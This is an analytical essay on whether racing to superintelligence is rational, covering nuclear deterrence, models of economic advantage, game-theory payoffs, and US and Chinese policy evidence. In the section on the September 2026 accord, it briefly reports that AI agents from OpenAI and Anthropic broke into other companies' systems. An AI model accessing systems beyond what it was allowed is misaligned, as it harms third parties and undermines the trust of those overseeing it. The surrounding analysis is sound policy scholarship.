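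A first strike would have to destroy submarines, missiles on trucks, bombers and buried stores of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could test, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the odds of success. Suppose an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, and each attempt was independent. Its chance of destroying them all would be about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it would still be only about 82 per cent.

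The defender could also make the attacker's task harder:

- **Decoys.** Fake launchers and submarines multiply the number of targets. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer.
- **Chance.** A commander who chooses by flipping a coin in private gives an AI nothing to predict.
- **Isolation.** Cutting launch systems off from outside networks keeps most hackers out, and printed tables of random codes could protect the radio links that remain.
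- **Safer waters.** If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.
- **Other ways in.** A missile shield would not stop a nuclear torpedo such as Russia's Poseidon, or a small bomb that agents had smuggled in beforehand.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how a modest nuclear arsenal can deter a much stronger state. The country has 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. He says that before nuclear weapons, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Now it is more like an auction, won by the side willing to accept more risk.

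AI could make hidden weapons easier to find, but it could also help hide them. A second Modern War Institute essay describes systems that might find a submarine from its wake or from tiny changes in water temperature, and underwater drones that could imitate a submarine to draw the hunters away. According to the essay, the advantage will probably pass back and forth, and any decisive lead is likely to be brief and hard to recognise at the time.

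Fearon's case is persuasive for a state that has already prepared its forces well. It is weaker for one that must build decoys or move its submarines after its rival's breakthrough, because the rival might act before the work was finished. Some of his countermeasures would themselves be dangerous, such as states hiding bombs in each other's cities. He also sets aside powers such as mass mind control, and admits he can suggest no defence against them. He complains that there is no way to discuss policy if AGI can do anything the laws of physics permit. That is a fair point about the debate, but it doesn't establish what a superintelligence could do.

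A lead would still have some value even if deterrence worked. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China seize Taiwan. Preventive war would also remain possible, since leaders might wrongly fear that deterrence was about to fail. Weisiger is more sceptical about the value of military superiority. The United States had ample force in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted. Conquest with AI would not make people easier to govern, especially if they suspected that every message from the victor was AI-generated propaganda.

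### Decisive economic advantage

A lead might also last without any war. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, uses a mathematical model of two rival blocs to ask when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would grow. A *decisive economic advantage* exists when the lead feeds on itself until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. The model expresses the gap in income per person as

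Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where Δκ is the gap in capital, Δx the gap in the quality of technology and Δz the gap in how widely each bloc uses AI, all measured in logarithms. Capital's share of income, α, is 0.3. Suppose the two blocs have equal capital, but the leader's technology is twice as good and its wider use of AI gives it twice the effective workforce per person. Its income per person is then 4^0.7, or about 2.6 times the follower's. If investors add capital until the capital gap matches the income gap, the ratio rises to four.

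Copying and competition tend to close the gaps in technology, use and hardware between a leader and its rivals, but each gap can also widen the others. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, the AI is no more productive than a person, and each gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own. The leader's advantage still grows, and after twenty years it is comparable to the one an intelligence explosion produces in the same model. The feedback in this example is close to the strongest that Sytsma considers, and nobody has measured it in reality.

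Estimates of how fast a technology gap might grow depend heavily on how much leaks to the follower. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes the leader's software progress four times faster, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy, and that the follower copies all but a quarter of the gain. The gap then grows at a rate of about 0.5 a year. If the follower copied all but a tenth, the rate would be about 0.2.

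Across thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, some leads fade and others become enormous. Followers do best when they respond early. They may be able to delay or prevent a lead that comes from investment and experience, but they are much less likely to stop an intelligence explosion once it is well under way.

The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that its owners can control it. It also describes wealth, not conquest, and Fearon would answer that a vastly richer state still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. Sytsma's work is therefore a stronger argument against the claim that no lead would last than against the claim that no lead would let one state overpower the rest.

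### Interfering with followers

The leading state might not give the others time to catch up. It could sabotage their projects, as Bostrom suggested, or deny them equipment. Scharre describes American rules that stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, from producing powerful chips for Chinese designers. He thinks the rules have minor gaps and that selling American chips to China would give up the advantage.

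CNAS recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops it first. Preparing to copy the technology makes sense only if a follower has some hope of catching up, and intervening makes sense only if a leader has some hope of preventing that.

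A leader could interfere with a follower more easily if it could see the follower's progress clearly. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, and even then some senior American officials refused to believe that their nuclear monopoly was over. According to the Modern War Institute essay, states will probably have no comparable way to detect superintelligence. A leader might attack a project that was years from success, or discover too late that its rival had caught up. Open attacks would also risk nuclear retaliation, so a follower with a secure deterrent would mainly have to worry about covert sabotage and a shortage of chips.

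### Evidence to watch for

Sytsma advises governments to watch for new capabilities and also for signs that leads are becoming self-reinforcing, such as rapid growth in the use of AI and in spending on hardware.

| What to observe | A lasting lead is more likely if | A fading lead is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| The best models on each side, once AI does most AI research | The gap in ability widens | The gap stays the same or narrows |
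| Copying | Followers fall back when leaders stop publishing and restrict access | Followers keep up anyway |
| Military adoption | Armed forces put new AI to use within months | Adoption still takes years |
| Production | Robots greatly shorten building and testing | Factories and test ranges remain the main delay |
| Nuclear forces | AI tracks submarines and mobile missiles faster than states can hide them | Decoys and concealment keep pace |

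The gap between the best models would be the most informative measure, but it is hard to observe because companies keep their strongest models private. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025, and Raschka's figure for December 2026 is three months. The shorter lag may not mean that China is closer in ability. If AI were now advancing twice as fast, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, three months would cover about as much progress as six months did before. The two estimates also used different methods, so they are only loosely comparable. Applying a single method every few months to both unreleased and public models would give a much better answer.

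## Whether racing is the rational choice

A government deciding whether to race has to guess what its rival will do, while the rival makes the same guess about it. Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, uses a number called a *payoff* to represent how good each outcome is for each side. Several researchers have modelled a race to superhuman AI this way, and they reach different answers mainly because they assume different payoffs.

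### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Suppose State A and State B must each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 1 |

If B holds back, A does better by holding back too (4 instead of 3). If B races, A does better by racing (1 instead of 0). This is a *trust dilemma*, also called a *stag hunt*, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag if they work together, though either might leave to chase a hare. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both states hold back and one where both race. Each is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither state would gain by changing its choice alone.

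Whether A should race depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is more than 50 per cent. At 60 per cent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2. At 40 per cent, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8. Two states could therefore end up in a race that neither wants just because each suspects that the other distrusts it.

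If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always 1 more than the 4*p* from holding back. A should race whatever it expects B to do, and so should B. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 4 each. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Trust does not help, since A would race even if it were certain that B would not. The payoffs would have to change, for example through a penalty of more than 1 for racing alone.

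The rational choice therefore depends largely on whether a state would rather race alone or have no race at all. Katzke and Futerman treat the rivalry as a trust dilemma, in which each state does best if neither races, because they think that even a lone racer would risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 0 if it holds back alone and 1 if both race. Holding back then has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the other state also holds back is more than one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. They therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep both states from racing. They put less faith in public promises, because a government that thought its survival was at stake would care little about the embarrassment of breaking one.

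The figure of 11 per cent depends on giving racing alone a payoff of 2. If that payoff is *R* and the others stay the same, the trust required is 1/(11 − *R*). It is 50 per cent when *R* is 9, and once *R* is more than 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. People who favour racing would probably set *R* high, since a state with no competitor could take its time over safety and still enjoy the prize. Katzke and Futerman would answer that a state concerned only with defence has no need to build the AI if it has no competitor, though a government that wanted superintelligence for other reasons, such as curing diseases, might build it anyway.

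### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models competitors who decide how careful to be, instead of only whether to race. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

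A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, a measure of how much the team minds another team winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader would like to be as careful as it can without letting the follower overtake it. Its limit follows in three steps:

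1. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, the follower's average payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To win instead, the follower has to make up for its lower ability by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Its average payoff is then just under *s* − Δ.
3. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore set its safety at Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, its safety rises to 0.5. The follower then gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by losing, and could get no more than 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by winning, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

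The term "enmity" is slightly misleading, because it also reflects how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a government values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −9. On the model's scale, where disaster is 0 and victory is 1, defeat is worth 0.9, so enmity is only 0.1. That government could loathe its rival and still be cautious, because it considers disaster much worse than defeat. In this model, better relations would reduce the danger, and so would convincing both governments that a disaster would be far worse than losing.

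### More competitors and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know anyone's ability, including their own. A team may, for example, know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. Every team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, where a high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose one of *n* such teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. If μ and the enmity *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five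 raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent.

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster is about 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. When skill matters less, adding teams increases the danger again.

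In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies makes the industry faster and more dangerous. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. This matters for states too, because several companies may race in a country whose government would prefer to hold back.

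The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that a race becomes more dangerous when the teams know how capable they are. The table shows the paper's formulas applied to two teams.

| Enmity and μ | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% chance of disaster | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
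| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival just behind has a reason to hurry. Without this information, a team has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that are racing to use a dangerous military technology. States that learn they are far apart in ability compete less, while states that learn they are close may compete harder. Governments may therefore still have reason to watch each other. The paper also finds that a race is usually more dangerous if a small advantage in performance makes a large difference to the odds of winning. People who expect an intelligence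 explosion believe roughly that a small lead in AI would have this effect.

### RAND's models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a model intended to be neutral, so that both sides of the debate could use it. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one of them will be first to build AGI, and it gets a payoff of *A* while the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x*, less than a half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers accidents, misuse and war.

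Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so the average gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, Abraham and colleagues call the game a coordination game, which works like the trust dilemma.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 60 = 18. If *c* is 10, both countries accelerate whatever they expect of each other. If *c* is 25, each would rather keep to the baseline as long as the other does, but it must think the probability that the other will hold back is more than 18/25, or 72 per cent. If *c* is 90, a probability above 20 per cent is enough.

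In this model, a country never does better by holding back while its rival accelerates, however large *c* becomes. This follows from the assumption that one country's acceleration brings the whole cost, so a second country adds no danger by joining in. If two reckless projects were more dangerous than one, a country might have reason to hold back alone. Abraham and colleagues list this as one way a more realistic model could give different results. They also mention that the second country might gain by learning from the first, and that a rushed project might have an accident, provoke a public backlash and end up slower.

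In the repeated version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Players in many repeated games cooperate because anyone who cheats will suffer for it later. AGI weakens this threat because its arrival ends the game. The same figures show that restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer. With *c* at 10, accelerating alone is worth 8 more than holding back if AGI arrives in that round. If countries must stick to one pace until AGI arrives, the returns from holding back in the meantime have to make up for this difference. Holding back has to earn at least 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and 8 more if the chance is 50 per cent. It is doubtful that holding back would earn anything extra, since a country with faster AI might well make more money before AGI arrives.

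The risk of disaster can also build up over many rounds until it outweighs the gain from unsafe play in each one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, each round, two safe players get 1 each and two unsafe players get 2 each. If only one plays unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 0.6, so unsafe play is always better within a round. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If the risk of disaster is more than about 13 per cent, both would do better to play safe throughout. Unsafe play still brings the same gain within each round, so a government that looks only one budget or one election ahead could keep choosing speed.

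Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, models the United States and China as choosing between cooperation and sabotage. The two economies would grow fastest if both cooperated, but in a single round each country does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and each makes the rivalry worse. Repetition could sometimes help in Abraham and colleagues' analysis, but it doesn't in Root's, so giving states more time doesn't necessarily make them more cooperative. Root finds room for cooperation only after adding dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse, AI with the wrong goals, and the spread of the technology.

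### When a pause serves a state's own interest

A state might do better to pause even if its rival races. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for that to be true. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that pauses and wins has none. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. Without one, winning is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, losing is worth 0.

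In one of the paper's settings, the two states are evenly matched and a modest advantage greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Racing against a pausing rival raises that chance from 50 to 82 per cent. Pausing is worth 0.5 on average and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so racing is better only if *C* is less than about 1.6.

If the rival races, pausing cuts a state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent. But a state that pauses and wins avoids the catastrophe that its rival might have caused. Pausing is worth 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15*C*, and racing is worth 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better once *C* is more than about 8.9. The same formulas give different limits under other assumptions:

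| Two states level with each other | Both race if *C* is below | Trust dilemma | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, small advantages matter a lot | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, small advantages matter less | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, small advantages matter a lot | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

In the top row, a government that thought a catastrophe was 5 times as bad as victory was good would hold back if it trusted its rival and race if it didn't. If it thought a catastrophe was 10 times as bad, it would hold back either way. This analysis improves on the claim that self-interest always leads to a race. But to hold back, the government would have to believe in both a 15 per cent risk and a very large loss, and keep believing in them even as its rival moved ahead.

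A clear lead makes restraint easier. In the model, racing gives a state a boost of 0.15. A state that is 0.2 ahead on the same scale still has a 62 per cent chance of winning if it pauses while the follower races. With this lead and the top row's settings, both states pause once *C* is more than about 3.6. When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The follower has little to gain from pausing because it would probably lose if both states paused.

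Whether racing is rational also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind will not use a risky technology before catching up if that state is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. The main concern is a follower that is both capable and very hostile. The result stated in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is consistent with this.

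The word "pause" is misleading, though, because Roussel and colleagues write about a moratorium on superintelligence, but in their equations one of the two states still wins after both have paused, and it wins in complete safety. In effect, their states choose only how carefully to race. A lasting ban would leave both states without superintelligence, and whether they would accept one depends on how much they value the world as it is, which the model doesn't include. "Baseline" in the RAND model has the same limitation. Katzke and Futerman come closer to the question of a ban, since holding back in their game means not building superintelligence at all.

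Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. As evidence, they cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit, and the safety institutes that followed.

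This shows that concern has spread, but not that any government puts *C* above 1.6, let alone 8.9. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues themselves say there is currently limited room for a moratorium that serves each state's own interest.

### Watching the rival

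In most of these models, each side chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. Real governments can change course when they see what a rival is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. Its players are two companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances steadily in the background, at a fraction *g* of the top speed of AI development, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of the safety research.

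A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Three cases follow, according to how dangerous it is to race:

- If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would do better by racing.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable.
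- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing is no longer stable, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research moving at half the top speed of development, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of that speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a company that slows down to match it gives up less progress. This supports spending money on safety even among rivals, though it helps only if the companies slow down.

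In the middle case, companies can keep to a safe pace because each knows that cheating would make the other start racing. This threat works only if each can detect cheating soon enough. When companies hide their best models until release, one that cheats can build a lasting lead before anyone responds, and if the delay exceeds a certain length, companies stop holding back. Companies already keep their strongest models private, and a military project would probably be even more secret.

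This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. They studied the effect of rivals knowing each other's *ability*, while Fudenberg and Koh study the effect of rivals seeing each other's *actions*. A leader may be frightened into hurrying if it learns that a rival is just behind, but reassured if it sees that the rival has slowed down. Ideally, inspectors could confirm that a state had stopped without revealing how good its AI was, but this would be hard in practice.

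Seeing a rival's actions sooner can also make a race harder to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, studies companies that cannot resume racing once they stop. Each may suspect that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Quicker detection can then make things worse, because each company would rather wait to see the other stop than stop first. Stopping first feels safe again only when detection is very fast. For two governments, this suggests that a fixed date for both to stop might work better than each offering to stop after the other does.

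### What the models cannot settle

The payoffs in all these models are assumptions, expressed as numbers or variables, rather than measurements. Working out what follows from them is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. A person who thinks racing is rational and one who thinks it is suicidal may agree on all the algebra and differ only over the value of *C*. The forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with sliders that let readers enter their own estimates, such as the probability of doom.

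A government's actions are also an unreliable guide to its beliefs. Under standard economic theory, investors should wait when a technology is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains this as a game in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first. That may be right, but the same behaviour would make sense if officials privately thought the danger was small, or if they mainly wanted economic growth and were not thinking about superintelligence.

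The people and organisations within a state also have different interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president who faces an election every four years may have reasons to act against the country's long-term interest. A defence ministry may want a larger programme because it wants a larger budget. Companies may lobby against a pause that would serve the public. A government could sincerely decide to hold back but fail to make its own agencies and companies comply, and its rival would have to guess whose decisions would prevail.

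Even two sensible governments could race because they disagreed about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries estimate the benefits and risks in the same way. Suppose instead that, in the example with a gain of 18, State A puts the shared cost at 10 and State B puts it at 25. State A will accelerate whatever B does. State B would prefer that both held back, but if it knows A's estimate, it will accelerate too, so A's optimism is enough to start a race. If B doesn't know A's estimate, holding back is its better choice only if it is at least 72 per cent sure that A will do the same.

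## Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

In a race, each side speeds up because it fears the other will finish first. The United States and China compete over AI, but they could be competing for customers or for better drones. Five kinds of evidence would suggest that their governments were racing to build superintelligence.

| Evidence | What would point to such a race | What people could mistake for it |
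|---|---|---|
| A stated goal | Leaders commit the state to building AI far beyond human ability before its rival does | Promises to lead or dominate AI in general |
| A dedicated programme | A state project with its own staff, computers and deadlines | A renamed office, or grants for using AI in science |
| Money | Public funds for training ever more capable general models | Budgets for drones, or companies' spending in pursuit of customers |
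| Secrecy | Researchers stop publishing, and the state restricts access to models and chips | Companies guarding trade secrets |
| Speeding up in response | A government hurries, or drops a precaution, because of its rival's progress | Both countries speeding up because AI has become profitable |

The last row matters most, because two states could both build superintelligence for their own reasons without racing each other. Secrecy is the hardest to judge, though even a well-hidden program can leave evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

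### What American leaders say they want

The most direct call for a race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites this as one example of how common the comparison with nuclear weapons has become. The Commission also wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI and cloud-computing companies, so the program would have left much of the work to private companies.

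President Trump's orders are less specific. In January 2025 he made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). That December, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he linked leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". He used the phrase "global AI dominance" again in an order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). His administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. According to *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the plan called for removing regulations that hold the technology back.

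Dominance in AI need not involve superintelligence. The January order takes its definition of AI from a federal statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set. That is broad enough to include a spam filter. If American companies sold most of the world's chips, models and drone software, Trump could fairly claim dominance even if no one had built a machine smarter than a person.

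Some of Trump's remarks go further. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September 2026 he told reporters that the contest with China would have a winner and a loser and no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anyone who believed that literally would find it hard not to race. But Trump also said the United States was "leading by a lot" and gave that lead as his reason for not wanting to cooperate much with China. He would probably sound more worried if he thought China might overtake the United States within months and then dominate the world.

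The measures Trump has declined to take are better evidence than his slogans. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an order on advanced AI, telling reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June he signed another version, which asks companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls this version watered-down and cites a Politico report that David Sacks, the White House's former AI "czar", had opposed the earlier one. Rivalry with China therefore either weakened a safety measure or gave Trump a convenient reason to weaken it.

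### The September order and accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House said the new term better captured the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Trump has since called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

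The term "Super Intelligence" now appears widely on US government websites, but this is little evidence of an American commitment to superintelligence. The order defines the term as whatever the statute already calls AI, which includes spam filters. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey describes the immediate change as linguistic. She notes that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition to Congress. The term would begin to indicate a commitment if Congress adopted a definition that meant AI beyond human ability and attached funding to it.

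The US government sometimes seems to use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Giella found that the State Department describes Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses the term "AI" four times. A Super Intelligence Task Force, led by the director of national intelligence, recently issued guidance on AI compliance, though its name might suggest a secret project.

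Domestic politics is enough to explain the renaming. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico, which described it as a rebranding "amid calls to rein in its development". OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and elections were five weeks away. In a poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

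On the same day, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have independent auditors test them, and have a committee of each company's board review the findings. They also said they would try to stop their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and talked of a board of about ten people to oversee it.

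Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the Trump AI accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

An executive apparently wrote his industry's promises and the president signed them, whereas a government running a crash programme would decide what to build and pay for it. Nobody promised to build superintelligence for the state or to slow down. OpenAI had slowed a little on its own the day before, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman said that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

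### Looking for an American programme

In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who runs it, called the change "a clear signal" of the department's direction. But *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said existing programmes, tenders and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". The best known of these is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that brings intelligence together and helps officers command forces. Maven may matter a great deal in a war, but it is part of the race in AI weapons, and nobody claims that it is a step towards superintelligence.

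The office has become more secretive. Its website used to list several officials and now lists two, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven. The secrecy could equally conceal a new project or vacancies. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty.

The Genesis Mission looks more like a dedicated programme. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Department of Energy runs it, using the supercomputers and data of the national laboratories that grew out of the original project. But its purpose is to speed up science with AI. The 12 Office of Science projects in its latest awards include one on chemical separation and one on reasoning about what lies underground. These laboratories would be an obvious place for a state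 superintelligence project if a future president wanted one, which is a reason to watch the programme but not evidence that such a project exists.

The US government also has not guarded AI as closely as it once guarded the atomic bomb. In 1946 Congress made it illegal to share atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing. That seems right, because a government that believed its survival depended on finishing first would be very unlikely to sell its rival the equipment for a share of the revenue.

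Washington also spends remarkably little on examining the most advanced AI. Niall Ferguson puts the budget of the federal centre that tests it at $10 million, less than a senior researcher can earn at a top company. A state project would need many people who understood these models, and this would be one natural place to gather them. (The Pentagon's own AI budgets are much larger, but much of that money pays for narrower military uses.)

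On the public evidence, the American government is not trying to build superintelligence itself, though a classified programme could exist. Several American companies are trying to build it, and the government has been reluctant to restrain them, partly because of China. Rivalry between states can therefore hasten superintelligence by discouraging regulation, even if no military has asked for the technology.

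### What China says and does

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The plan also called for civilian and military researchers to share their advances. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, said that China should attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence" while guarding against its risks. The Chinese phrase can mean AGI in the Silicon Valley sense or AI with many uses, a difference that is often lost in English translation.

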